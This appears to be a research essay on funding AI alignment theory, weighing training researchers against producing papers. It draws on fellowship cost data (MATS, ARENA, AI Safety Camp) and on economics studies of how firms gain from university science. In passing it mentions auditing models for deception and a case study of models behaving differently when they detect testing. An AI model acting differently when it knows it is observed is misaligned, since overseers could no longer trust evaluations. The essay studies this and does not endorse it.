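Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later explained that firms sometimes do pay for skills that rivals could use because training often raises a worker's wage by less than it raises her output. Rivals may be unable to tell how good she is, or she may find it difficult to look for another job. Suppose that after training she produces £70,000 a year but her best outside offer is £60,000. Her employer keeps £10,000 a year, or £30,000 over three years, which covers the £25,000 cost of training. The gap between output and wage has to grow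 with training, however. If the firm already paid her £10,000 less than she produced before training, and would do the same afterward, it would gain nothing by training her.

On this account, firms will still train too little. The employer in the example keeps only a third of the £90,000 gain, so it would refuse to pay for training that cost £50,000, even though the total gain would exceed the cost. Pavitt mentioned a related effect in Japan, where workers rarely changed employers and firms therefore had more incentive to train them. He accepted that this might explain some of the differences between countries, though he thought their institutions mattered too.

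Employers have a harder time recovering the cost of training when the research is open. Pavitt cites the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, who observed that because the results of basic research are public, training in it lets employers make better-informed choices about whom to hire. A company can read a theorist's papers before making an offer. This helps match people to jobs, but it also makes it harder for the first employer to keep part of the gain from training, which it could do when other firms knew less about its researchers. So firms have less reason to pay for training in open theory than for training in work they keep secret.

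### Safety work and wages

The poaching argument applies only partly to alignment. Suppose the same £25,000 buys training in alignment theory. Afterwards the worker produces £45,000 a year for her employer, £5,000 more than before, and her work also reduces risks to people outside the company, a benefit worth £100,000 a year. Over three years the training adds £315,000 of value. But rivals will bid only up to £45,000 for her, so her wages rise by £15,000 in total. She won't pay £25,000 for that, and neither will a firm that can keep only part of the £15,000.

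If training costs c and, for n years, raises a trainee's yearly output from x to y and gives outsiders a yearly benefit of s, the market will provide it when n(y − x) is greater than c. Society gains from it when n(y − x + s) is greater than c. Becker's reply and Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation are both about how employer and worker divide y − x. Neither covers s, which is not part of anyone's wage. Some companies do pay for safety fellowships, perhaps because safer products sell better or because their staff care about safety for its own sake, but nothing obliges them to count all of s.

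This argument differs from Pavitt's and in one respect conflicts with it. Firms poach only people whose skills they want. If training in alignment theory makes someone much better at capabilities research, she has a private reason to get trained, and she may well take a capabilities job. A training grant then pays for something she might have bought herself, and it adds to safety only if someone offers her a safety job that pays as much. If the training is useful for almost nothing except alignment, no rival will poach her, but she has no private reason to train. The case for public money is strongest here, and it has little to do with poaching.

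It is also a case for funding jobs as much as training. If a charity or government topped up the pay for alignment work to £60,000, the trainee in the example would gain £60,000 over three years and could sensibly pay for the course herself. But she would have to trust that the funding will still be there when she finishes, and alignment funding has not been very predictable. UK AISI changed its mind about a second round of the Alignment Project within months.

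Countries also lose trained researchers to one another. Many foreign students leave Britain after their education and, as the SPRU team pointed out in 2000, take the benefits of their training with them. In alignment, Britain still benefits somewhat when a student trains in Cambridge and then makes an American company's model safer, because British people will be exposed to that model. Governments therefore have less reason to worry about emigration in alignment than in, say, aircraft engineering, but more reason to worry that each country will wait for others to pay for the training, as countries do with published research.

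### What alignment researchers claim for theory

Interpretability is the best place to look for the view that alignment research is valuable because of the people it trains, since interpretability researchers have written so much about why their work matters. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for interpretability that Neel Nanda, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had heard. Most are about using the results, for example to audit a trained model for deception or to give regulators tools to check it. The list does not include training researchers, or recruiting them as a benefit in its own right.

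The closest point to this view in Nanda's list is in the entry on threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system might go wrong. Nanda wrote that if interpretability researchers found a real example of a model pursuing the wrong goal, the finding would make it easier to convince sceptics and might lead more people to work on the problem. Two other entries predict a "cultural shift" in machine learning, in which the whole field comes to expect to understand how its models work and therefore notices how little it does. A small discussion group rated all 19 arguments, placing threat models fourth and the cultural shifts fourteenth and sixteenth. It rated highest the argument that interpretability would speed up other alignment research. Nanda warned that these ratings were off the cuff and that nobody should take them seriously.

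Nanda has nevertheless done a great deal to build the field. By early 2023 he had left Anthropic and was writing materials to help newcomers into interpretability, as he told Daniel Filan (2023). Later that year, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, which began as a critique of Nanda's list, criticised most of the arguments for expecting the results to be useful. Nanda has since become more sceptical of some results himself. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described a case study of how models behave when they can tell they are being tested. Ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer a network completely had been useless there, but simply subtracting a model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another had worked. Someone who sees trained people as the main return could reply that the ambitious work had trained the people who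 found the simple method. That may be true, but the talk is not evidence for it, since the method is simple enough that other training might have led to it.

The general case for field-building is that recruits bring ideas. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that most clever people are outside AI safety, so reaching them is critical to starting new lines of research. It plays down the risk that rapid growth would lower the field's quality, because later stages such as research grants and advanced courses can keep standards high. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggests that some people in technical or policy jobs might do more good by bringing others in. These arguments are not specific to theory. Work on existing models also attracts recruits, and there are more jobs for them.

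One argument for theory in particular is that it attracts different people. Mathematicians and physicists who find routine machine learning dull may join a field where they can prove theorems. Pavitt's 1991 point that most technologies draw on skills from many disciplines supports this, as does the Alignment Project's choice of complexity theory and economics as priorities. Attracting these people has a second benefit if some of them would otherwise have done capabilities research. But the skills overlap, so theory could also introduce people to AI whom capabilities teams then hire.

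The clearest discussion of theory as training is Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), which explains why he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings academics from other fields into AI safety. Kidd helps run MATS, a larger programme that places trainees with experienced mentors. He and his colleagues call people who link exploratory theory to experiments, and sometimes start new research approaches, "Connectors". He thinks Connectors take years to develop and ideally need a programme of 12 to 24 months, but MATS lasts 10 weeks, with an optional four-month extension. MATS also selects people to suit its mentors' existing projects, so most of its trainees are "Iterators". The few Connectors who succeed usually go on to build organisations, teams or sources of funding. Kidd also observes that the AI safety job market has little demand for Connectors. This fits the case in which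 nobody poaches the trainee because nobody is hiring, although a person who founds an organisation creates jobs for others.

One of PIBBSS's leaders replied that its fellowship was "largely a talent intervention" meant to serve the field. This is close to the strong claim that people are the main return on basic alignment research, but it describes a fellowship, which exists to develop people, and not theory grants in general. Kidd's first reason for giving was the research itself, which he thought was unlikely to succeed but might be critical in the worst cases, such as an unexpectedly sudden jump in AI abilities. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until that year, also judged it by its research, and admitted to being less than happy with the output of the first two years. Ammann wanted to fix this by bringing theory into closer contact with experiments, and did not argue that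 the fellows had learned a lot anyway.

The strong claim therefore has no obvious defender among alignment theorists, most of whom want the theorems themselves. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* is explicitly for people who want to solve the hardest parts of the problem, not for those who are mainly looking for a job. This is roughly what Pavitt would have expected. Mathematicians seldom take up a problem to become employable, and students may learn more from a supervisor who badly wants the answer.

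One could also claim that agent foundations teaches a distinctive way of thinking, such as looking for the worst case before trusting a method, or asking what a word like "goal" means before trying to measure one. ARC's researchers practise the first habit daily when they look for ways a proposed method could fail. The idea is plausible, though advocates of the field usually defend these habits as ways of getting the right answer and rarely as training for other jobs. In the discussion of *How educational courses help build fields*, a commenter with experience of teaching newcomers thought that most people taking a popular introductory course in AI safety would gain little from a week on agent foundations so early on, and that many would wonder why they had been taught it.

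## The view that researchers should be trained directly on applied problems

If most newcomers gain little from agent foundations, a funder who mainly wants trained people could leave it out. On this third view, Pavitt may be right that people matter more than papers, but that doesn't justify paying for theory. A government that wants people to check AI models for dangerous behaviour can have them practise on current models with someone skilled at it.

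If a theory grant and a cheaper applied programme train equally good researchers, the theory grant is the better purchase only when its findings are worth more than its extra cost. A funder who expects little from those findings should therefore choose the applied programme. Defending theory as training requires showing that it produces better researchers, or that the applied programme costs more than it appears to.

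### How a fellowship works

MATS comes close to what this view recommends. In summer 2026 it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of the minimum standard, and the rest went through a second round of scoring. About 600 people then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. MATS made roughly 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

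The summer programme ran for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing time, plus housing, meals and travel. Each place therefore cost at least $27,000, not counting living expenses, travel or staff. Fellows normally work full time on a research project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck.

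About three-quarters of MATS fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so the short route often takes roughly 9 to 15 months in total. For winter 2027, MATS is offering $6,400 a month during the 12-week programme and $7,680 a month during the extension. Someone who stays for a full year's extension will receive about $111,000 in stipends alone.

Companies supply many of the mentors. For one large group of projects, Anthropic runs an opening session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere propose work they would like to supervise. Fellows have about a week to try out projects before stating their preferences. They learn by working on questions that likely employers have chosen, which is an advantage on this view. Mace AI's fellowship at the University of Virginia instead funds a doctoral student, so it adds to a long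 research training rather than replacing it.

ARENA, the course in machine learning engineering that Open Philanthropy funded, mostly teaches and leaves research until the end. The 2026 summer course had an optional week on the basics of neural networks, then a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and the evaluation of language models, followed by a week of projects. ARENA received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. On average, they rated their own skill in reinforcement learning at 3.0 out of 10 before the course and 6.0 afterwards. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, so by their estimate the five-week course saved them less than five weeks. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work.

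A course like this can be cheap. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a version that taught part of ARENA's material on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne. It cost 899 Australian dollars per participant, with free rooms and volunteer organisers.

When the MATS fellowship surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skill, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that it had given them a mentor's reference. Respondents could name several benefits, and people who had done well were probably more likely to answer. Even so, a good part of what fellows gain seems to be a way to show employers what they can do.

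### What employers say they lack

In May 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS published the results of 31 interviews with people in the field as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Large AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments, followed by Amplifiers, who help other researchers get more done, for example by managing projects. Small safety organisations also looked for Iterators with some experience. These employers have little reason to hire someone who has spent three years on Solomonoff inductors.

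MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations without spare mentors hire people who need little supervision, and capable beginners can't get in. Employers relied most on references from researchers they trusted who had worked with the candidate. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This handicaps theorists whose supervisors are unknown in AI safety, however good those supervisors are.

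The employers wanted Iterators now, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. They also valued research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance, and found it hard to teach. They said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior engineers, who often accepted bad code. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, likewise calls for experienced managers who can oversee work done by AI.

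These answers give some support to training in theory. A student who has spent years on a question that nobody knew how to pose may have better judgement than one who has run a mentor's experiments for three months. Several employers complained that three-month projects were too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision. But nobody in the interviews asked for theorists specifically, and people can also develop good judgement in other ways. Companies tend to use their own engineering staff to fill jobs that put safety research into products, and neither a theory doctorate nor a fellowship helps much with those jobs.

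The formula MATS used in 2026 to score applicants to its empirical track, which covers experiments on existing models, shows how a theorist would fare. Research skill counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the mentor's subject. A theorist who scored 9 out of 10 for research would then drop to 5.4, which would lower the overall score by 1.8 points out of 10. With 18 applicants for every place, that would probably be enough to lose the place.

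MATS has a stake in these findings, since it trains people for the employers it interviews. It describes the later study as a synthesis of impressions, with no counts of how many employers held each opinion. When a reader asked whether the 2024 predictions had come true, the interviewer replied that MATS had not formally checked but thought they were broadly right. If the jobs for Connectors don't appear, people who trained for them will have been badly advised.

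### What a new researcher costs

AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which teams spend a few weeks on a project with a mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated how much the camp spends for each person who becomes a safety researcher because of it. Arb looked up 101 people from three past camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, who might have become safety researchers anyway. This left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101.

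From this Arb guessed that 5–10% of future participants would be new researchers. The organisers expected to spend $60,000–$300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. The cost per new researcher would then range from $6,000 (at $60,000 and 10%) to $60,000 (at $300,000 and 5%). Arb's headline range is $12,000–$30,000. For comparison, one charitable fund's grants to people teaching themselves the field came to about $53,000 for a year.

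The estimate rests on only eight people, and if the 101 were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. In Arb's survey of past participants, 4 of the 24 who replied said that the camp had been pivotal for them. If they were the only ones among all 249 attendees, the rate would be only 1.6%, and each new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000. Publishing after a camp also doesn't prove that the camp was the cause, because people who apply are already interested in AI safety. Arb did the study for the camp's organisers, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp and that the organisers could comment on a draft.

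The calculation also leaves out costs after the person enters the field. Arb estimated that supporting a researcher with charitable grants costs about $80,000 a year, so a recruit whom the same funder continues to support soon costs far more than the camp did. Holton accepted that costs at different stages can't be compared cleanly, since many people go from the camp to MATS. Each programme may count a researcher who attended both as its own success.

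In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, had a more elaborate model built. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work, done now, by a scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI models with specially designed inputs. For each participant, the model multiplies the chance and value of a research career by the person's ability. It then adds up the years of that career, weighting each by the relevance of the work, the person's productivity, the chance that they are still in AI, and how far off the year is. Finally, it subtracts the value of what the person would have done without the programme.

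A simplified example in the model has a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years on a relevant topic, so each is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years. The ten together are worth 11.6 years, or 58 years per $1 million. With all the adjustments, the model gives these results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Years per $1 million |
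|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The figures depend heavily on guesses. Most of the assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought" and were later adjusted to make them consistent. The model assumes that research a year from now is 20% less valuable than research today, which is the main reason the figure for undergraduate stipends falls from 18,000 to 340 in the last step. The results depend even more on CAIS's opinion of which topics matter, and the model's builders accept that two plausible opinions could give results a thousand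 times apart. The value of training a theorist, for example, can range from zero to enormous depending on the user's opinion of agent foundations. A companion model for professionals rated a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference at 29,000 years per $1 million, about 85 times the figure for undergraduate stipends, because it assumed that the event slightly influenced the research of a few hundred people for years afterwards.

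The comparison is unfair to the PhD student because the model counts an undergraduate's whole later career but stops counting the PhD student when the five years of funding end. This leaves out the benefit that Pavitt thought most important. The model's other numbers suggest that the omission is large. The model assumes that the student is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and it counts a new PhD as 0.67 of a scientist on average. If the student kept to that topic, the first year after the doctorate would be worth 10 × 10 × 0.67 = 67 years, or about 20 after the discount for delay. Even if lower output and the chance of leaving AI halved that, it would still exceed the 8.7 years that the model assigns to the entire doctorate.

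Holton converted the camp's results into the same unit by assuming that each recruit does ten years of quality-adjusted research. At $30,000 per recruit, that gives 333 years per $1 million, almost the same as the figure for the undergraduate stipends. The agreement is weak evidence because it depends on the ten-year assumption, and assuming three years would give only 100.

### Whether training needs live research

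People who want to fund theory can reply that short programmes only look cheap because they rely on mentors whom others trained at length. MATS needed 100 mentors for its 120 fellows in summer 2026, and twelve weeks is rarely enough to train a new mentor. A programme that doubled its intake would soon face the shortage of senior researchers that employers described.

The fellows often arrive with long training too. At ARENA's 2026 summer course, 12 of the 26 who finished had a PhD or were working towards one, in fields that included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Universities had already taught them how to do research, probably with a good deal of public money, and the price of a five-week course doesn't include that cost. This supports funding basic research in general more than funding alignment theory, since a funder could leave physics departments to train physicists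 and pay only to move them into alignment work.

There is good evidence that the quality of a supervisor's own research matters. Martin and Tang had not tested whether good departments produce good students or merely attract them. Waldinger (2010) tested this in *Quality Matters* by studying German mathematics in the 1930s. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 Germany had lost 41 of its 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17, while Munich lost none.

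These dismissals changed the quality of departments for reasons unrelated to the talent of their students. Waldinger studied 690 people who received mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938, and measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. The method compares changes in affected departments with changes elsewhere. Suppose the share of students who published in a top journal fell from 30% to 20% in departments that lost good professors, and from 18% to 17% in departments that lost none. The affected departments would probably have fallen by one percentage point anyway, so the dismissals account for the other nine.

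Waldinger found that when a department's quality was one standard deviation higher, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal, compared with an average of 24%. Their chance of becoming a full professor was 10 points higher, against an average of 19%, and they received 6.3 more lifetime citations, against an average of 11. *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's companion study, found that the quality of the local department made no difference to the output of professors, who depended on good co-authors instead. Young researchers need strong colleagues nearby more than established ones do, apparently because they don't yet have a network elsewhere.

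The study measured success in academic mathematics, which may be a poor guide to who will be useful on a company's safety team. Part of the effect may come from contacts and references, as it does for MATS alumni. Since Waldinger compared stronger researchers with weaker ones in the same discipline, the results can't show that students learn more from basic than from applied research. They do suggest that a funder should look for the best researchers as mentors and be wary of teaching that is separate from research.

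MATS can claim to meet that standard. Its fellows do live research, and many of their mentors are leaders in the field. It has also begun to produce its own mentors, such as Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research and supervises fellows. So the reply that training needs live research is strong against a course like ARENA but weaker against MATS. To defend theory grants in particular, one would have to show that good applied mentors need a background in theory, and the evidence on fellowships doesn't show this.

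A better objection to short programmes is that they give trainees too little time. Waldinger's students spent about three years on their dissertations, whereas a MATS fellow who sees a mentor for an hour a week gets twelve hours of individual supervision before any extension. In August 2026 MATS itself opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, arguing that fundamental problems often take years of concentrated effort.

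### Theory inside a fellowship

MATS also trains theorists. Its theory track includes agent foundations, interpretability theory and formal models of trust, and MATS justifies the track by saying that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems in AI safety. It looks for people from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, philosophy and economics who can work on questions that partly involve finding the right definition. One mentor in agent foundations judges applicants roughly by multiplying their philosophical skill by their mathematical skill, because someone who lacks mathematical skill will struggle to produce proofs, and someone who lacks philosophical skill may not see which theorems are worth proving.

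A funder can therefore support theory through short programmes. The track keeps the weekly meetings, the stipend and the deadline of an applied fellowship, and fellows are supposed to finish with a paper or some other written result. But MATS says theory usually takes longer than experimental work, and it expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends.

The track also depends on organisations that do theory all year round. ARC hosts fellows with strong mathematics backgrounds at its Berkeley offices, where they spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. ARC can offer this only because someone already pays its staff to do the research.

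## Whether industry draws on papers or on people

A company could use ARC's theory by reading its papers or by hiring someone who has worked there. Economists have studied which of the two helps firms more, using surveys, patent records and, lately, the text of hundreds of thousands of PhD dissertations. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment, so the evidence comes from other industries, such as chemicals, electronics, software and medicine.

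### Linking universities to firms

The most ambitious study of this question is *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023). It covers 3,372 publicly traded American companies that did research and held patents, and follows them from 1986 to 2015 to see what happened when universities produced more journal papers, more PhD graduates or more patents.

The team first had to decide which papers, graduates and patents were relevant to each company. It sorted journal articles into 25 broad fields, such as mathematics or chemical sciences, and looked at which fields each company's scientists had recently published in. If a company published 70% of its papers in chemistry and 30% in physics, the team counted its supply of relevant knowledge as 70% of that year's chemistry papers plus 30% of the physics papers. The method for university patents was similar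 but used much narrower technical classes.

Patents rarely cite dissertations, so to link graduates to companies the team used a language model to compare the abstracts of 771,023 American science and engineering dissertations with those of company patents. A dissertation counted as relevant to a company if it was among the 1,000 closest matches to any of the company's patents. For example, in 2000 Arifur Rahman finished an MIT doctorate on the wiring inside computer chips. The model ranked his dissertation close to 15 patents from the chip company Lattice, none of which cited it. Lattice hired Rahman in 2001, and he later produced patents for Lattice, Intel and others.

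### Using Congress to find the cause

Comparing these numbers directly would mislead, because when a technology takes off, universities train more people in it and companies patent more, even if neither causes the other. The team therefore used changes in university output that came from federal budget politics and had nothing to do with technology.

House and Senate subcommittees draft the budgets of the agencies that fund research. The budgets tend to be larger when more of a subcommittee's members are Democrats, and smaller when the majority party holds a bigger share of the seats, perhaps because a party with a narrow majority must offer the other side more. Arora and colleagues predicted each agency's research budget from these two shares alone. They then traced the predicted money to the professors who supervised dissertations, and from the dissertations to the companies.

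Suppose the dissertations most relevant to a battery maker come from laboratories that depend on the Department of Energy, and those most relevant to a drug company come from laboratories that depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An election changes the energy subcommittee, and the Department of Energy's research budget rises while the NIH's does not. Five or six years later, the battery maker has more relevant graduates to choose from. If its patents then grow faster than the drug company's, the graduates are a likely reason, because battery technology did not influence the election.

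The table gives the estimated effect on an average company of one standard deviation more of each university output.

| Company's own activity | More relevant PhD graduates | More relevant university patents | More relevant university papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | +53% | −51% | No clear effect |
| Scientific publications | +22% | −33% | No clear effect |
| Well-known scientists employed | +9% | −8% | Very small increase |
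| Research spending | +33% | −38% (uncertain) | No clear effect |

This evidence supports Pavitt's claim about graduates. University patents reduced companies' own research. They also reduced the companies' market value, which suggests that start-ups used the patents to compete with them. This matters less for alignment theory, which produces hardly any patents. The result for papers is a problem for Nelson and Arrow, whose case for public funding rests on firms being able to use published knowledge for free.

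### How big the effects are

The 53% needs some care because one standard deviation is a very large change here. The average company had about 6,400 relevant dissertations in a five-year period, and the standard deviation was about 9,700, so the figure describes a company whose supply of graduates rises to two and a half times its former level. The underlying estimate is an elasticity of 0.338, so 10% more relevant dissertations lead to about 3.3% more patents. The 53% comes from extending the slope at the average in a straight line. Applying the elasticity to the whole increase gives 2.51^0.338 = 1.37, or 37% more patents. By the same method, the fall caused by university patents is 24%, not 51%.

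The elasticity of company patents with respect to papers is 0.021, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.045. Even at the top of that range, a one-standard-deviation increase in papers would raise a company's patents by only about 6%. The range is narrow enough to suggest that any effect is small.

Each patent can add as many as 1,000 dissertations to the measure of graduates, so a company that patents more will appear to have more relevant graduates, whether or not they helped. The team also tried two measures based on the mix of a company's past patents, which don't grow with their number, and the effect of graduates remained just as strong (elasticities of 0.330 and 0.433). With these measures, however, papers also had a positive effect on patents (elasticities of 0.049 and 0.061). Both effects are statistically significant, but they are a small fraction of the effect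 of graduates.

The effect of papers may also look weak because the 25 fields are so broad. A company that publishes in mathematics is credited with every mathematics paper, including thousands it could never use. But one of the alternative measures of graduates used the same broad fields and still showed a large effect, so crude measurement can't be the whole explanation.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) found that papers still had no effect after three, five or ten years, according to their slides for a National Academies webinar, *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*. Restricting the count to Nobel-winning papers and the papers that cite them made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that a few great results make up for the rest. However, these checks were ordinary comparisons that did not use the Congressional method, and ten years is short compared with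 the time between Maxwell's work and Marconi's.

### More hands or better ideas

The study's economic model treats the cost of an invention as an inventor's wage multiplied by the time the invention takes. If inventors earn $100,000 a year and an invention takes two years of work, it costs $200,000. Published knowledge should shorten the work, and more graduates should lower the wage because companies compete less for each one. Cutting either the time or the wage by 10% lowers the cost to $180,000.

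In this model, companies benefit from the number of graduates, whether or not those graduates learned anything special from basic research. Many of the 771,023 dissertations are in engineering and other applied subjects. The results therefore support funding researchers over funding papers, but they do not help a funder choose between a doctorate in agent foundations and one in testing existing models. Someone who wants to train people directly on applied problems could cite the study as easily as Pavitt could.

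Arora and colleagues think their results may also explain why productivity has grown slowly while science has expanded. If firms benefit from research only when it comes with a person or a patent, the benefit doesn't spread for free.

### Companies at the frontier

The average company in the sample is a poor model for an AI developer. The working paper defined frontier firms as the top tenth each year by number of patents that combined technologies in a new way. These firms gained about 50% more from graduates than the others did, and university patents did them little or no harm.

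The working paper did not test whether frontier firms also gained more from papers. The later version did, and its conclusion is more qualified. Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026) reported in April that *Management Science* had accepted this version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*. The same five economists still find that PhD graduates and university patents are the main routes from universities to companies, and that papers have little direct effect on the average firm in the short run. But the response to papers varies widely, and they do more to support companies' own research in the life sciences and among firms near the technology frontier.

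AI developers probably belong in that second group. Large companies in most industries have withdrawn from basic research since the 1980s, but AI is one of the exceptions. Arora and colleagues cite figures showing that companies wrote 10% of the papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2004 and 30% in 2016. People who write papers for the same conferences as academics can usually read academics' papers too. Economists call the ability to understand and use outside research absorptive capacity. The team's main guess, which they label speculation, is that most companies ignore what universities publish because they lack this capacity.

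This evidence has limits. The data stop in 2015, the year of OpenAI's founding, and cover only publicly traded companies. In the working paper, computing and software firms responded to graduates and papers much as other firms did. Absorptive capacity also depends on the subject. A developer may have hundreds of people who can follow a paper on training methods and nobody who can follow one on Solomonoff inductors, and it would be no better able to use the second paper than a steelmaker would.

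Patents are also a poor guide to alignment research, because its main benefit goes to outsiders. The effects on companies' own publications and hiring are more relevant, and these also came from graduates but not, on average, from papers.

### What managers say

Managers give a different answer when asked directly. In 1994 a team at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed the heads of industrial research laboratories across American manufacturing. *Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used the replies to study how public research reaches industry. Walsh (2001) put the number of replies at 1,267 in a talk, *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D*.

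About 41% of managers rated published papers and reports at least moderately important to their laboratory, more than for any other channel. Informal conversations with academics followed at 36%, then conferences at 35% and consulting at 32%. Recently hired graduates came sixth at only about 20%, just behind research that companies had commissioned from universities. Patents and licences ranked lower still, except in the drug industry.

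This is hard to reconcile with Martin and Tang's claim that recruitment is the most important way firms benefit. The survey has a large sample and covers the whole of manufacturing, and its respondents were in a position to know. It also suggests that the channels are linked. Walsh noted that laboratories that valued one tended to value the others, since someone who reads an interesting paper may then arrange to meet its author.

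The managers did not think public research was central to their work. Customers (named by 90% of respondents) and the firm's own factories (74%) were by far the most common sources of new projects, according to INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002). But 29% of manufacturers' projects drew on findings from public research, and 22% used instruments or techniques that came out of it. Public research helped firms finish existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones. A theorist who explains why a company's monitoring system can't work would help with an existing project.

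More managers valued research in engineering and applied science than in the basic sciences, with the main exception being biology in the drug industry. Materials science had the widest influence, followed by computer science. This is only partly encouraging for alignment theory, which borrows from computer science but is closer in style to pure mathematics.

Ponomariov and Boardman conclude in *Organizational Behavior and Human Resources Management for Public to Private Knowledge Transfer*, a review for the OECD, that industry most values the channels that involve the closest relationships. That fits the high scores for conversations and consulting in the Carnegie Mellon survey, but not publications ranking first. Reviews may disagree partly because some count how many firms use a channel while others measure how much the heaviest users get from it.

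### A science as training and a science as news

An older survey distinguishes two things that the Carnegie Mellon questions combined. In the early 1980s, Alvin Klevorick, Richard Levin, Nelson and Sidney Winter ran the Yale survey of industrial research. They asked roughly 650 research managers in 130 industries to rate how relevant each science was to their technology and, separately, how relevant current university research in that science was. A high score on the first question and a low one on the second would mean that a company needs people who know the subject but doesn't need the latest papers.

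Mathematics and physics, probably the closest analogues to alignment theory, show this pattern. About a third of the industries rated physics highly as a science, and about a quarter rated mathematics highly. Only four or five rated current university research in either subject as highly. Engineers use calculus and electromagnetism every day but can spend a whole career without needing a theorem published in the past decade.

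Nelson and colleagues thought new physics did reach industry, but slowly, through what graduates had learned and through applied subjects such as electrical engineering, which turn it into methods. A funder could read this as support for Pavitt, since people carry the knowledge. It also supports funding research for its results, if the funder is willing to wait, because the physics that graduates learn was first published in papers.

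Unlike mathematics, alignment theory doesn't yet have a stock of old results that almost every technology needs. Companies that value a mathematician's training mostly value linear algebra, probability and the habit of careful proof, which a student learns before starting on alignment. The Yale results are therefore a better argument for mathematics departments than for grants in agent foundations.

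Two studies look at the researchers themselves. Martin and Tang cited Zellner's finding that scientists take problem-solving skills into industry more than the latest theory. It came from a survey, published in 2003, of scientists who had left the institutes of the Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research, for jobs in companies. Zellner relied on the scientists' own judgement of their skills, and they may have been good at unfamiliar problems before they joined a Max Planck institute.

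In *Wrapping It Up in a Person* (2015), Nikolas Zolas and colleagues matched payroll data on graduate students supported by research grants at eight American universities with Census Bureau employment data. The title comes from a remark, usually credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person. Almost 40% of those who received doctorates between 2009 and 2011 went into industry, where they tended to join large, high-wage workplaces in high technology and professional services.

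This shows that research grants send many trained people to companies, but not what the companies gained from them. High wages suggest that the companies gained something, since firms don't usually pay extra for nothing, but firms might also be paying for talent that the grants did not create.

Patent records suggest that companies also came to rely more on such people. In *The Influence of University Research on Industrial Innovation*, Kim, Lee and Marschke counted inventors on company patents who had earlier appeared on a university's patents or who held an advanced degree. Industry's use of inventors with university research experience rose steadily between 1985 and 1997, both across the economy and in drugs and semiconductors. Some of that rise may only reflect the rapid growth in university patenting over the same years, which put more academics in the records.

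Arora and colleagues discuss work by Valentina Tartari and Scott Stern, who found that more funding for universities led to more start-ups nearby, while more funding for national laboratories did not. Both kinds of institution publish research, but universities also produce many graduates, which may explain the difference. The institutions differ in other ways too. For example, a national laboratory that works on nuclear weapons would not be expected to generate start-ups nearby.

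### When access to papers mattered

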